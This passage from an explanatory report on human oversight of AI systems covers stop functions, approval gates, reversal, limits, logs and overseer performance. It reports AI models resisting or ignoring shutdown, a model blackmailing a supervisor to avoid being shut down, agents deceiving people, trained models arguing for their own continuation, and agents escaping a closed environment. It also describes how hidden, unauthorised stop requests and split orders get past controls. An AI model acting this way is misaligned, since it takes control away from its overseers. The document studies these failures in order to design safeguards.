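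These figures come from runs in which nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. A user instruction to comply lowered the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the user added that it should comply even if this left its task unfinished, and to 2 per cent when the user told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

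Most models were also more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, according to Benavoli and colleagues' account of the experiment. Developers use the system prompt for standing instructions, which are supposed to take precedence over what the user writes. A provider who put the shutdown instruction there could therefore make it less effective.

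Critics say that the test measured confusion more than resistance. The models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything except prevent this. Thorstad cites a follow-up in which researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to comply, which was to ask for the next problem. Resistance disappeared, even when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad also points out that the original test used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

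The last objection applies only to the runs with an explicit instruction, since three models resisted in most runs without one. The point about confusion is stronger, and it makes the experiment poor evidence that models want to survive. But that point is less reassuring for someone who needs a stop function, because the purchasing agent will always have an instruction to finish the orders, and a buyer in a hurry will not explain whether "stop" takes priority over it.

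*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in more detailed scenarios, with a workplace, message logs and tools the agent could use. When facing shutdown or new restrictions, the agents took a harmful action, such as deceiving someone, 15.8 per cent of the time, less than the average of 20.9 per cent across all kinds of scenario. The rate was 26.0 per cent where the temptation was to take a shortcut.

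The figures of 15.8 per cent and 95 per cent measure different things, so comparing them does not show that realism makes resistance rarer. Chen and colleagues counted harmful actions of a given type, whether or not they had any effect on a shutdown. An agent could lie to a colleague and then stop on command, or ignore the command without lying to anyone. Other language models also wrote the scenarios and judged most of the results, although people who checked a sample of 60 agreed with the judge about harmful actions in 95 per cent of cases.

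In a well-known 2025 experiment, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often one would. In Chen and colleagues' scenarios, agents did so only 0.3 per cent of the time.

### Results from late 2026

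*ShutdownMod*, by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues including Thornley (2026), reports the largest recent test. The researchers took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, inserted a request to stop at various points, and observed what each model did next. Seven models, six wordings, ten positions and 150 tasks or sessions gave 63,000 tests. The operator signed each request with a digital key, and the model could ask to have the signature checked before deciding.

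Overall, the models failed to comply in 3.6 per cent of tests on tasks at a computer's command line, 0.8 per cent on another set of tasks, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' conversations. No model complied every time. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks. Its last two columns come from smaller tests with no signature check. For the last column, Biyani and colleagues hid an unauthorised stop request in a file or query result that the agent read, so the right response was to carry on.

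| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped at a hidden, unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
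| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that stopped most readily for the operator also tended to stop for an impostor. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 hidden requests. Fable 5 obeyed only one, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests. A model that cannot tell who is asking has to either obey some impostors or ignore some genuine requests. The check seems to help a good deal, but the accompanying instructions also told the models explicitly that they could stop, so the signature may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers did not test whether the check would have exposed the hidden requests.

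Models sometimes failed to stop even when they knew that the request was genuine. In the developers' conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had asked for a check and learned that the signature was valid. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason, and others misread the request. For example, when told that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop immediately, Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

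In most failures on the programming tasks, the model issued its next command without refusing to stop, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them. This behaviour is milder than what Schlatter and colleagues measured, because a model could fail by carrying on, without getting past any shutdown mechanism. The two sets of rates therefore cannot be compared to measure how much models have improved, though it is encouraging that Grok 4.6 nearly always stopped when a signature check was available.

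A failure rate of 1 or 2 per cent is high for a stop function, though it would be low for a conversation. If the chain sent a stop message to a thousand copies of an agent and 1.4 per cent of them ignored it, 14 would keep buying juice. The example specification for the warehouse robot allowed one failed stop in a million, whereas even the lowest of the three overall rates, 0.8 per cent, is 8,000 in a million.

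None of these tests establishes why a model keeps running. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), an attempt to make a small model readier to accept shutdown, warns that choosing to keep running in a test does not demonstrate that a model is motivated by self-preservation. The outcome is the same either way, but the cause matters to the developer because clearer instructions may fix a misunderstanding, whereas a trained tendency may need more training to remove.

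Training can make a model argue for its own continued operation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that models trained on examples that treated their continued operation as worth preserving argued against shutdown and replacement in 36 new scenarios. They did so most strongly when the training examples had spelled out the reasons in the first person. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued its case but neither refused nor deceived anyone. If a company buys a model and trains it further on its own data, the original developer's shutdown results may no longer apply.

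### A halt that does not need the model's agreement

Conventional software can enforce a halt whatever the model produces, so a provider does not have to wait for a model that always agrees to stop. Enforcement is also much easier to test than the model's disposition, which takes thousands of runs with different tasks and wordings to check and yields only a rate of compliance. A tester can check the gateway by replacing the model with a short script that imitates the worst possible one, without having to find a model that resists or know why one might. After the stop, the script keeps sending orders, repeats them through every connected service, and asks for the block to be removed. The gateway passes if nothing gets through.

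Enforcement of this kind fails if the model can reach the software that enforces it. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of their closed environment and reached the open internet. Perez considers the ability to work around a halt to be the difference between agents and older machines such as escalators, and finds that engineers have made progress on resistance to being stopped but have no robust solution. The script described above would not have found the agents' way out, because it tries only the routes the tester has thought of. Improving a model's disposition is therefore still worthwhile, as a second line of defence against gaps nobody has noticed.

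The AI Act touches on this in recital 73, which states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot itself override and that it responds to the human operator. Recitals, which form the Act's preamble, help courts interpret the articles but do not impose duties of their own. Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure but does not mention a system that might override it.

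The stop-button requirement, read with the recital, rules out the easiest solution, which is a line in the system prompt telling the model to accept shutdown. Such a line is not the kind of constraint the recital describes, since Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs even with the strongest wording. A gateway that the agent cannot change comes much closer.

An operator may want a model to do more than halt. If the buyer stops the purchasing agent while it is moving the milk order to a new dairy, she may want it to report which orders are half finished before it shuts down. The gateway can block the orders, but it cannot make the model give her an accurate list.

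## Override, reversal, approval steps, limits and logs

Stopping the purchasing agent halts its good orders along with the bad ones. Providers can also build narrower functions. Some let an overseer override one output, reverse one action, or approve or reject an action before the system takes it. Others limit what the system can do when nobody is watching, or log what it did. Engineers can specify and test most of these functions as precisely as a stop function, but each one still depends partly on the people who use it.

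### Disregarding and overriding an output

Overriding an output means replacing it, while disregarding it means carrying on as if the system had never produced it. A recruiter who disregards the CV screener's ranking might read the applications in the order they arrived. If she overrides it, she might move applicant number 60 into the top five.

The override and disregard functions work only if no later step acts directly on the screener's output. The software can store the screener's ranking in one field and the recruiter's decision in another, and let the program that sends invitations read only the decision. If the recruiter accepts the ranking, the software copies it into the decision field. If she overrides it, her own ranking goes there, and if she disregards it, the field stays empty until she decides. AESIA advises recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally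 did, so an override should not erase the original ranking.

To test the override, a tester moves the applicant ranked 60th to first place, runs the screener again with some new applications, and checks who receives an invitation. The software fails the test if the second run restores the old ranking, which can easily happen if it recalculates every score overnight. To test whether users can disregard the ranking, the tester processes the same applications twice, once with the ranking disregarded and once with the screener switched off, and the results should be identical. If rejection letters go out in order of score when the ranking is disregarded, some part of the software is still using it.

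No such test can show that a recruiter overrides rankings when she should. Suppose 10 out of 100 rankings are wrong. One recruiter overrides those 10, a second overrides 10 correct ones, and a third overrides none. The function passes its test with all three because it carries out whatever overrides they make. Counting overrides doesn't distinguish the first two recruiters, who each made 10. To tell them apart, someone has to decide independently which rankings were wrong.

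AESIA's example of an insulin pump has the same limit. The patient receives a proposed dose only after a doctor has confirmed or adjusted it. A tester can check that the pump delivers the dose the doctor approved, but judging whether that dose is right takes medical knowledge.

### What reversal can and cannot undo

How far an overseer can reverse an action depends on the kind of action. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, from three kinds that do change something.

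| Kind of action | Example | What reversal achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Undoable | Editing a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version | The earlier version returns exactly |
| Compensable | Paying for an order that the supplier will refund, less a fee | A different but acceptable result |
| Irreversible | Sending a message that contains a customer's private details | Nothing, because the recipient has read it |

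Once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, no planning method can avoid the cost of compensating for it. Zhai and colleagues state this as a proposition, though it follows almost directly from their definitions. Even a better model, for example, cannot recall a sent email. The provider can lower the cost only by changing the tools, such as by adding a cancellation function, or by postponing the irreversible steps. The purchasing agent could prepare its orders overnight as drafts and send them at seven, when a buyer is at her desk.

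How far back the agent goes also matters. Zhai and colleagues have the agent return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants. In tests with simulated tools for tasks such as planning a trip, an agent following this rule did as well as one that started over, and wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message. They disagree because one email can have two kinds of effect. If an agent emails a supplier to order too much juice and attaches the staff list by mistake, a second email may cancel the order but can't make the supplier forget the names. Waghmare and Sufi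 classify an action by its most serious effect, which is the safer rule for a provider to follow.

For actions that can be undone, *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of the affected file, settings or database before the agent overwrites or deletes anything. For compensable actions, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires the provider to pair each action with another that offsets it. If the purchasing agent has placed an order, paid for it and booked a delivery, the software cancels the delivery, requests a refund and then cancels the order.

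Saving a copy is often not enough. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Someone or something has saved the earlier state in full.
- Whoever wants to restore it already has the authority to do so without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

Even then, an undo function can destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four test files. A method that compared the three versions of the file removed only the agent's edit, and when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added. The researchers chose these cases to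 test particular weaknesses, so the results show how an undo function can fail but not how often.

A pass-or-fail test for reversal therefore has to check that the agent's change is gone and that later work is still there. A tester who only compared the database with its original state would have passed the faulty undo, because the undo had restored that state exactly.

Whether compensation is good enough depends on context. A refund may fully settle a juice order, but it doesn't help a shop that had no milk on Saturday. The interface can at least avoid overstating what can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an undo screen that previews which steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot undo.

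Reversing an action can also be a mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after someone wrongly accuses them of an error. The researchers added a gate that blocked rollbacks and deletions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. In tests of two models, the gate reduced these over-corrections by about 72 per cent.

### Approval before an action

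If an action can't be undone, a person can only control it by approving or rejecting it beforehand. AESIA contrasts approval before each action with a design in which the system acts alone and a person can reverse the result later. It does not particularly recommend the second design for high-risk systems, because the effects on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

An approval step is a point at which the system cannot proceed until a person consents. For the purchasing agent, it could work like this:

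1. The model requests an action, and the gateway compares the request with the approval rule.
2. If the action needs consent, the gateway stores the exact request and sends nothing.
3. The gateway shows the buyer the supplier, quantity and price, and whether she could cancel the order later.
4. The buyer consents or refuses through a channel that the agent cannot use.
5. The gateway carries out the stored request once, or discards it. If she doesn't answer before a deadline, it discards the request.

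The tester checks this by replacing the model with a script, as with the stop function. The script sends an order without waiting for consent, raises the price after the buyer has agreed, reuses an old consent, forges a new one and lets a deadline pass. The gateway passes if it lets through only the orders the buyer approved, exactly as she approved them and only once each.

Telling a model to ask before acting does not create an approval step. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) draws this lesson from Summer Yue's experience with OpenClaw.

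The harder part is deciding which actions need consent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks, in which the software first refuses actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), an experimental agent that works in a web browser, the developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs consent and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or place an order, so a language model judges each click. A tester can establish that uploads always wait for consent, but can only estimate how often the model misjudges a click.

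Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy for each class of action:

| Effect of the action | Default policy |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | The agent acts alone |
| Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | The agent acts, then notifies a person |
| Someone can compensate for it at a known, limited cost | The agent asks, or uses a budget approved in advance |
| Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | The agent asks every time |
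| Irreversible | The agent never acts on its own authority |

They applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can use. In their draft classification, 333 tools change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 make irreversible changes. But when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe than the draft's. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see the result. Software can apply the policy consistently once somebody has classified the actions, but the classification depends on judgement and on the setting.

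### An approval rule with thresholds

Suppose the purchasing agent places 400 orders on a normal day, averaging €200 each and €80,000 in all. The gateway could apply this rule:

1. Refuse any payment to a company that is not on the supplier list, any message containing staff or customer data, and any request to change the gateway.
2. Allow reading, drafting, and orders from listed suppliers that cost up to €500 and are no more than three times the shop's usual quantity.
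3. Hold everything else for the buyer, including larger orders and emails that promise a supplier something.

The €500 threshold balances the buyer's time against the errors that get through. The table gives illustrative figures for four thresholds, assuming each decision takes 30 seconds. A faulty juice order costs €2,400.

| Orders that need consent | Requests on a normal day | Buyer's time | Holds the faulty juice order? |
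|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 3 hours 20 minutes | Yes |
| Above €250 | 80 | 40 minutes | Yes |
| Above €500 | 20 | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Above €2,500 | 1 | 30 seconds | No |

A threshold for single orders is easy to get around, even by accident. The agent could split a €2,400 order into five orders of €480, and each would pass. The gateway therefore has to add up the orders that each shop places with each supplier during the day.

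The juice fault would also produce up to 400 nearly identical approval requests within 20 minutes. A buyer who saw them one at a time might approve the first few and then keep clicking without checking the rest. It is better to group them into one request that shows the number of orders (400) and their total (€960,000, twelve times the usual cost). A tester can check the grouping, the daily sums and how the system handles orders just above and below €500, but whether the buyer was right to approve a €700 cheese order depends on that shop's cheese sales.

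### When consent becomes a habit

Most evidence on how people answer approval requests comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This figure proves little by itself, since most of the requested commands are probably safe.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and those who reached 50 requests may already have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most requests with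 an automatic check. Even so, a refusal rate of 17 per cent is far too low for a safeguard.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing of a security or privacy problem involving agents didn't seem to help either, as the figure was 70 per cent among developers who knew of one and 43 per cent among those who did not. The developers were reporting their own habits, and heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, though the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much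 people used agents.

Many users switch the requests off. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak review by users was a factor in 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any instructions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that requests show whether an action is reversible. It also warns designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

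Sending fewer approval requests may not be enough. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of these excessive actions. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group let more of the excessive actions through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. The two approval rates are not strictly comparable, because the second group saw requests only where they had chosen "ask", but there is no sign that fewer requests made people stricter.

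Changing what people decide on looks more promising. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its plans but 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, so the figures don't measure attention alone. But they suggest that a buyer might look more closely at an hourly list of held orders, with totals and unusual quantities at the top, than at 20 separate pop-ups.

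Anthropic's solution is a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks those it rates as risky. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A classifier can reduce the number of approval requests, but it makes errors, so it cannot replace a fixed rule such as refusing every payment to an unlisted company.

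### Limits on permissions, spending and rate

Limits apply even if the buyer approves everything. A permission limit restricts which actions a system may take and which accounts and data it may use. A spending limit caps the money it may commit in a given period, and a rate limit caps the number of actions it may take in that time. The gateway checks each request against all three limits and refuses any request that would break one.

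Spending limits are easy to get wrong. Suppose €1,000 remains of the day's €100,000 and two sub-agents each request an €800 order at once. If the gateway checks the balance for both before it deducts either, both orders go out. It has to reserve the money for the first order before it checks the balance for the second. A tester can send the two requests together and check that only one gets through, then repeat the test after a restart to make sure the day's spending total has not reset to zero.

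Permission limits often allow more than they appear to. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A tester therefore has to try to produce each forbidden result through permitted actions. For example, if the purchasing agent may not delete files but may run any script, the tester has it run a script that deletes a file.

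Rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", are easier for users to understand than lists of technical commands, but a person or program has to identify which tools are capable of deleting. Yan used a language model to label the tools, and a "never" rule then failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. For limits that must hold, the provider should list each permitted tool and account.

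Two permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Reading a confidential price list may be fine, and so may emailing a supplier, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the prices. Waghmare and Sufi's software tracks whether the agent has read data. Once it has, any action that could send data out needs approval unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have held all 29 actions for approval, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that tracked only reading and writing. It would have held the other 11 because it treated web visits as a way for data to leak. The rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

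The right numbers depend on the business, and someone at the chain has to raise them before a busy period and remember to lower them afterward.

### Event logs

An event log records what the system and its overseers did, in time order. For the purchasing agent, the gateway can write one entry before it carries out an action and another with the result, so that a crash in between still leaves a trace. It sends each entry to storage that the agent cannot alter.

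A tester can run a script of 20 known events, including an override, a refused approval and a stop, and compare the log with the script. The log passes if all 20 events appear in order with the right details, and if attempts to edit them from the agent's account fail. The tester should also fill up the log's storage and check that the system responds as specified. The specification has to define whether the system halts at that point or carries on without a record.

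Two draft standards cover logging. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The European one, *prEN 18229-1* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), relies on the international standard for some of its requirements. The details may still change, since Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached public enquiry.

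The free sample of the international draft sets out several requirements:

- Logging must record events that help identify when the system may present a risk, and that help people monitor it in proportion to its risks.
- Where managing risk requires it and it is technically feasible, people must be able to trace how events relate to one another.
- The organisation must identify what the log needs in order to stay confidential and accurate.
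- As applicable, the technical documentation must justify how the provider chose the events to log, and say what happens when logging fails, for instance because the memory is full.

The draft is less strict about timestamps, which entries "should" have. In a standard, that word marks a recommendation. The draft lists a user's override as an example of an event type. Two later clauses cover events triggered by human oversight and information that every log must contain, but only their headings are free to read.

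The free sample of prEN 18229-1 contains little beyond definitions and headings. The headings include choosing and continually reassessing which events to log, storing and protecting the logs, and helping deployers monitor the system. For biometric identification, they include the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the result. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, says the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users.

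Under the international draft, the events a provider must log depend on risk, so two providers could log different things and both comply. This is probably unavoidable. An investigator who suspects that the CV screener ranks women lower needs some record of applicants' sex, but the warehouse robot's log doesn't need one. Keeping that record also creates a privacy risk, which the provider has to weigh against the record's value.

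A log is also useful only if somebody reads it. Only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. Some products make this fairly easy, and Soldani notes that Claude Code can export its permission decisions. If the purchasing agent's log showed that the buyer approved 60 orders in two minutes, her manager would have good reason to check how the requests reach her.

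### Blocking a biometric match until two people confirm it

If a shopping centre uses cameras to recognise people it has banned, the two-person check in Article 14 applies. The corresponding technical measure prevents a match from having any effect until two different accounts have confirmed it.

The software stores a possible match where the security guards cannot see it. It then shows the camera image and the database photograph to two reviewers, and hides each reviewer's answer from the other. If both confirm the match, the software releases it to the guards. If either rejects it, or a deadline passes, the guards never see it. The contents list that DIN published for the draft oversight standard has a heading on mechanisms for reviewers' independence, and hiding the answers is an obvious candidate for such a mechanism.

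The tester tries to release a match with one confirmation, with two from the same account, and with two that refer to different photographs. The tester also requests the match directly from the database, bypassing the review screen. The block passes if nothing reaches the guards until two accounts have confirmed the same match.

How much the second reviewer helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms a false match with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The probability that both confirm it is

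*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches (*p*), both will confirm 1 per cent if their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), 5.5 per cent at *ρ* = 0.5, and 10 per cent if the second always copies the first (*ρ* = 1). The correlation may be high even if the reviewers never speak, because a false match often shows two people who look alike, which is hard for anyone to judge. Requiring a second check also means that more true matches are missed. If each reviewer recognises 90 per cent of true matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 81 per cent.

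The block controls only what passes through the software. If a reviewer phones a guard after seeing the first image, the guard can act before anyone has confirmed the match. The shopping centre has to prevent that through its own rules and choose reviewers who are good at comparing faces.

### Before, during or after the harm

A stop function acts once something has started to go wrong. The other functions act at different times, and some don't need anyone's attention at that moment. The table shows what each would do about the faulty juice orders, assuming the thresholds above and the earlier 110-second stop. The two-person block also acts before any harm, but it applies only to biometric matches.

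| Function | When it acts | Needs a person at that moment? | Effect on the juice orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | Before | No | None, because the supplier is on the list |
| Approval step | Before | Yes | Holds every order until the buyer decides |
| Disregard or override | Before, if the output waits for a person | Yes | Lets the buyer drop or correct a held order |
| Spending limit | During | No | Allows at most 41 wrong orders in a day |
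| Rate limit of 2 payments a minute | During | No | Allows about 4 before the stop takes effect |
| Stop function | During | Yes | About 37 leave before it takes effect |
| Reversal | After | Usually | Cancels the orders that the supplier will take back |
| Event log | Throughout, but mainly useful after | Only to read it | Shows which orders to cancel |

The approval step works best here, but only because someone had anticipated unusually large orders. Suppose the supplier had made the opposite change, from cases of twelve to single bottles. Each order would cost about €17, well below every threshold, and the gateway would let all of them through without requiring approval. The shops would keep running out of juice until somebody noticed, stopped the agent and corrected the quantity.

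## Requirements on people: understanding, vigilance and judgement

To stop the undersized juice orders, somebody has to recognise that the agent is causing the empty shelves and have enough authority in the company to halt it. Articles 14 and 26 require people who can do this, and no provider can supply them along with the product.

### What a provider cannot supply

The CV screener's provider can write in the manual that scores are less accurate for applicants with career breaks. A recruiter understands this limit only if she remembers it when she comes across such an applicant. She also needs to know how common career breaks are among the people who apply to her company, which the provider could not know. If an update fixes this weakness and introduces another, what she learned is out of date.

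The correct interpretation of a system's output similarly depends on what the system is used for. A score of 82 may be good evidence about an applicant for warehouse work but poor evidence about an applicant for a pharmacist's job, even though both recruiters see the same score and explanation.

Awareness of automation bias is even harder to specify, because the bias affects attention. A recruiter can recite the warning from her training and still not notice that she stopped opening the applications an hour ago. The software cannot detect this from her decisions, because a recruiter who reads an application and then agrees with the score clicks the same button as one who reads only the score. Baum and Laux point out that two people with the same role in a process may differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it.

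The provider can give a recruiter's account permission to override a ranking, but it cannot give the recruiter competence or authority. If her manager wants a written justification for every override and none for accepting the ranking, she will probably override rankings less often than she should.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an overseer needs to reduce risk. It defines an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions, which the table applies to the warehouse supervisor and her stop button.

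| Condition | What it means | What the stop function supplies | How the supervisor could lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can take some action that makes a relevant difference | The power to halt the robot | The button is broken |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and about what would reduce it | Nothing | She does not know that the robot brakes late on a wet floor |
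| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | Nothing | After six dull hours her mind has wandered |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Nothing | Her bonus depends on how many shelves the robots move |

A stop function therefore meets one of the four conditions, and only for harms that stopping the system can prevent. Sterz and colleagues suggest that, for a tool that assesses university applicants, it might be enough if the overseer can disregard or overwrite the output and report problems to the provider.

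A good stop function can also make the other conditions easier to meet. The emergency-stop standard requires that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button, so the supervisor needs to know and decide less. Sterz and colleagues count even a reflexive slap on the button as self-controlled. A recruiter has no comparable option, because they cannot reject a ranking by reflex.

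The first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so on this account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A recruiter with one afternoon to review 400 applications cannot know enough about most of them, so it would be wrong to hold her responsible for every error she misses. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

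Sterz and colleagues found that most of Article 14 fits their conditions. Overriding and stopping require causal power and self-control, while understanding and interpretation require epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in Article 14, since the law regulates what people do. They also noticed that Article 14 mentions interpreting the output but not the input. For example, a recruiter may interpret a low score correctly but be unable to see that the software dropped the second page of the CV.

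The definition requires "sufficient" power and knowledge but does not say how much is sufficient, so it gives an inspector no threshold to check against. Sterz and colleagues left this vague on purpose, because the same oversight may be effective in one context and not in another.

### The same overseer in two companies

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people tell a signal from background noise. For an overseer, the signal is a wrong output. Her hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she rejects.

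Suppose the supermarket chain's CV screener produces 1,000 assessments, of which 50 are wrong. The recruiter has a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. She finds 30 errors, misses 20, and rejects 95 of the 950 sound assessments. A second company uses the same screener for jobs that suit it better, and only 5 assessments in 1,000 are wrong. If the recruiter moved there and kept the same rates, she would find 3 errors, miss 2, and reject about 100 sound assessments.

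Whether she is useful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In the table, rejecting a sound assessment has a weight of 1, for the time a colleague spends redoing it, and missing an error has a weight of 10.

| | 50 errors in 1,000 | 5 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 30 | 3 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 2 |
| Sound assessments rejected | 95 | About 100 |
| Share of her rejections that are correct | 24% | 3% |
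| Cost with no overseer | 500 | 50 |
| Cost with this overseer | 295 | About 120 |

The overseer reduces the total harm from missed errors and wrong rejections by two-fifths at the supermarket chain but more than doubles it at the second company, although neither she nor the interface has changed. At the chain, her review is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 3 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected assessment (95 ÷ 30). At the second company, a missed error has to do more than about 33 times as much harm (99.5 ÷ 3). A missed tumour might easily meet that condition, so the arrangement that isn't worthwhile for recruitment could be worthwhile for a medical device with the same error rate.

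The theory also separates an overseer's skill from her strictness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well she tells wrong outputs from sound ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence she wants before she rejects an output. Her *d*′ is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 and her *c* is 0.51. Both are the same in the two companies, so an assessor who graded only her skill would miss the difference between the companies.

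Her best strictness does change. If correct decisions cost nothing, she minimises the total cost by rejecting an output when the evidence is at least

*β* = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a sound one, where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong. This gives 1.9 at the chain and 19.9 at the second company. Her actual threshold, *e* raised to the power *d*′ × *c*, is 2.2. She is about as strict as she should be at the chain and far too suspicious at the second company. If she raised her threshold to 19.9, she would reject only about four assessments in 1,000 and usually find none of the five errors. The cost would be 47, barely below the 50 with no overseer at all. At her level of skill, no degree of strictness makes her much use there.

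In practice her rates would not stay fixed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled images and the share of target images varied. When targets were rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when 10 per cent of the images were targets. Their task was similar to overseeing an AI system, so the recruiter at the second company would probably reject fewer than 100 sound assessments and might find fewer than 3 errors. That could save money in recruitment, where false alarms make up most of the cost, but it is dangerous where a missed error can kill someone.

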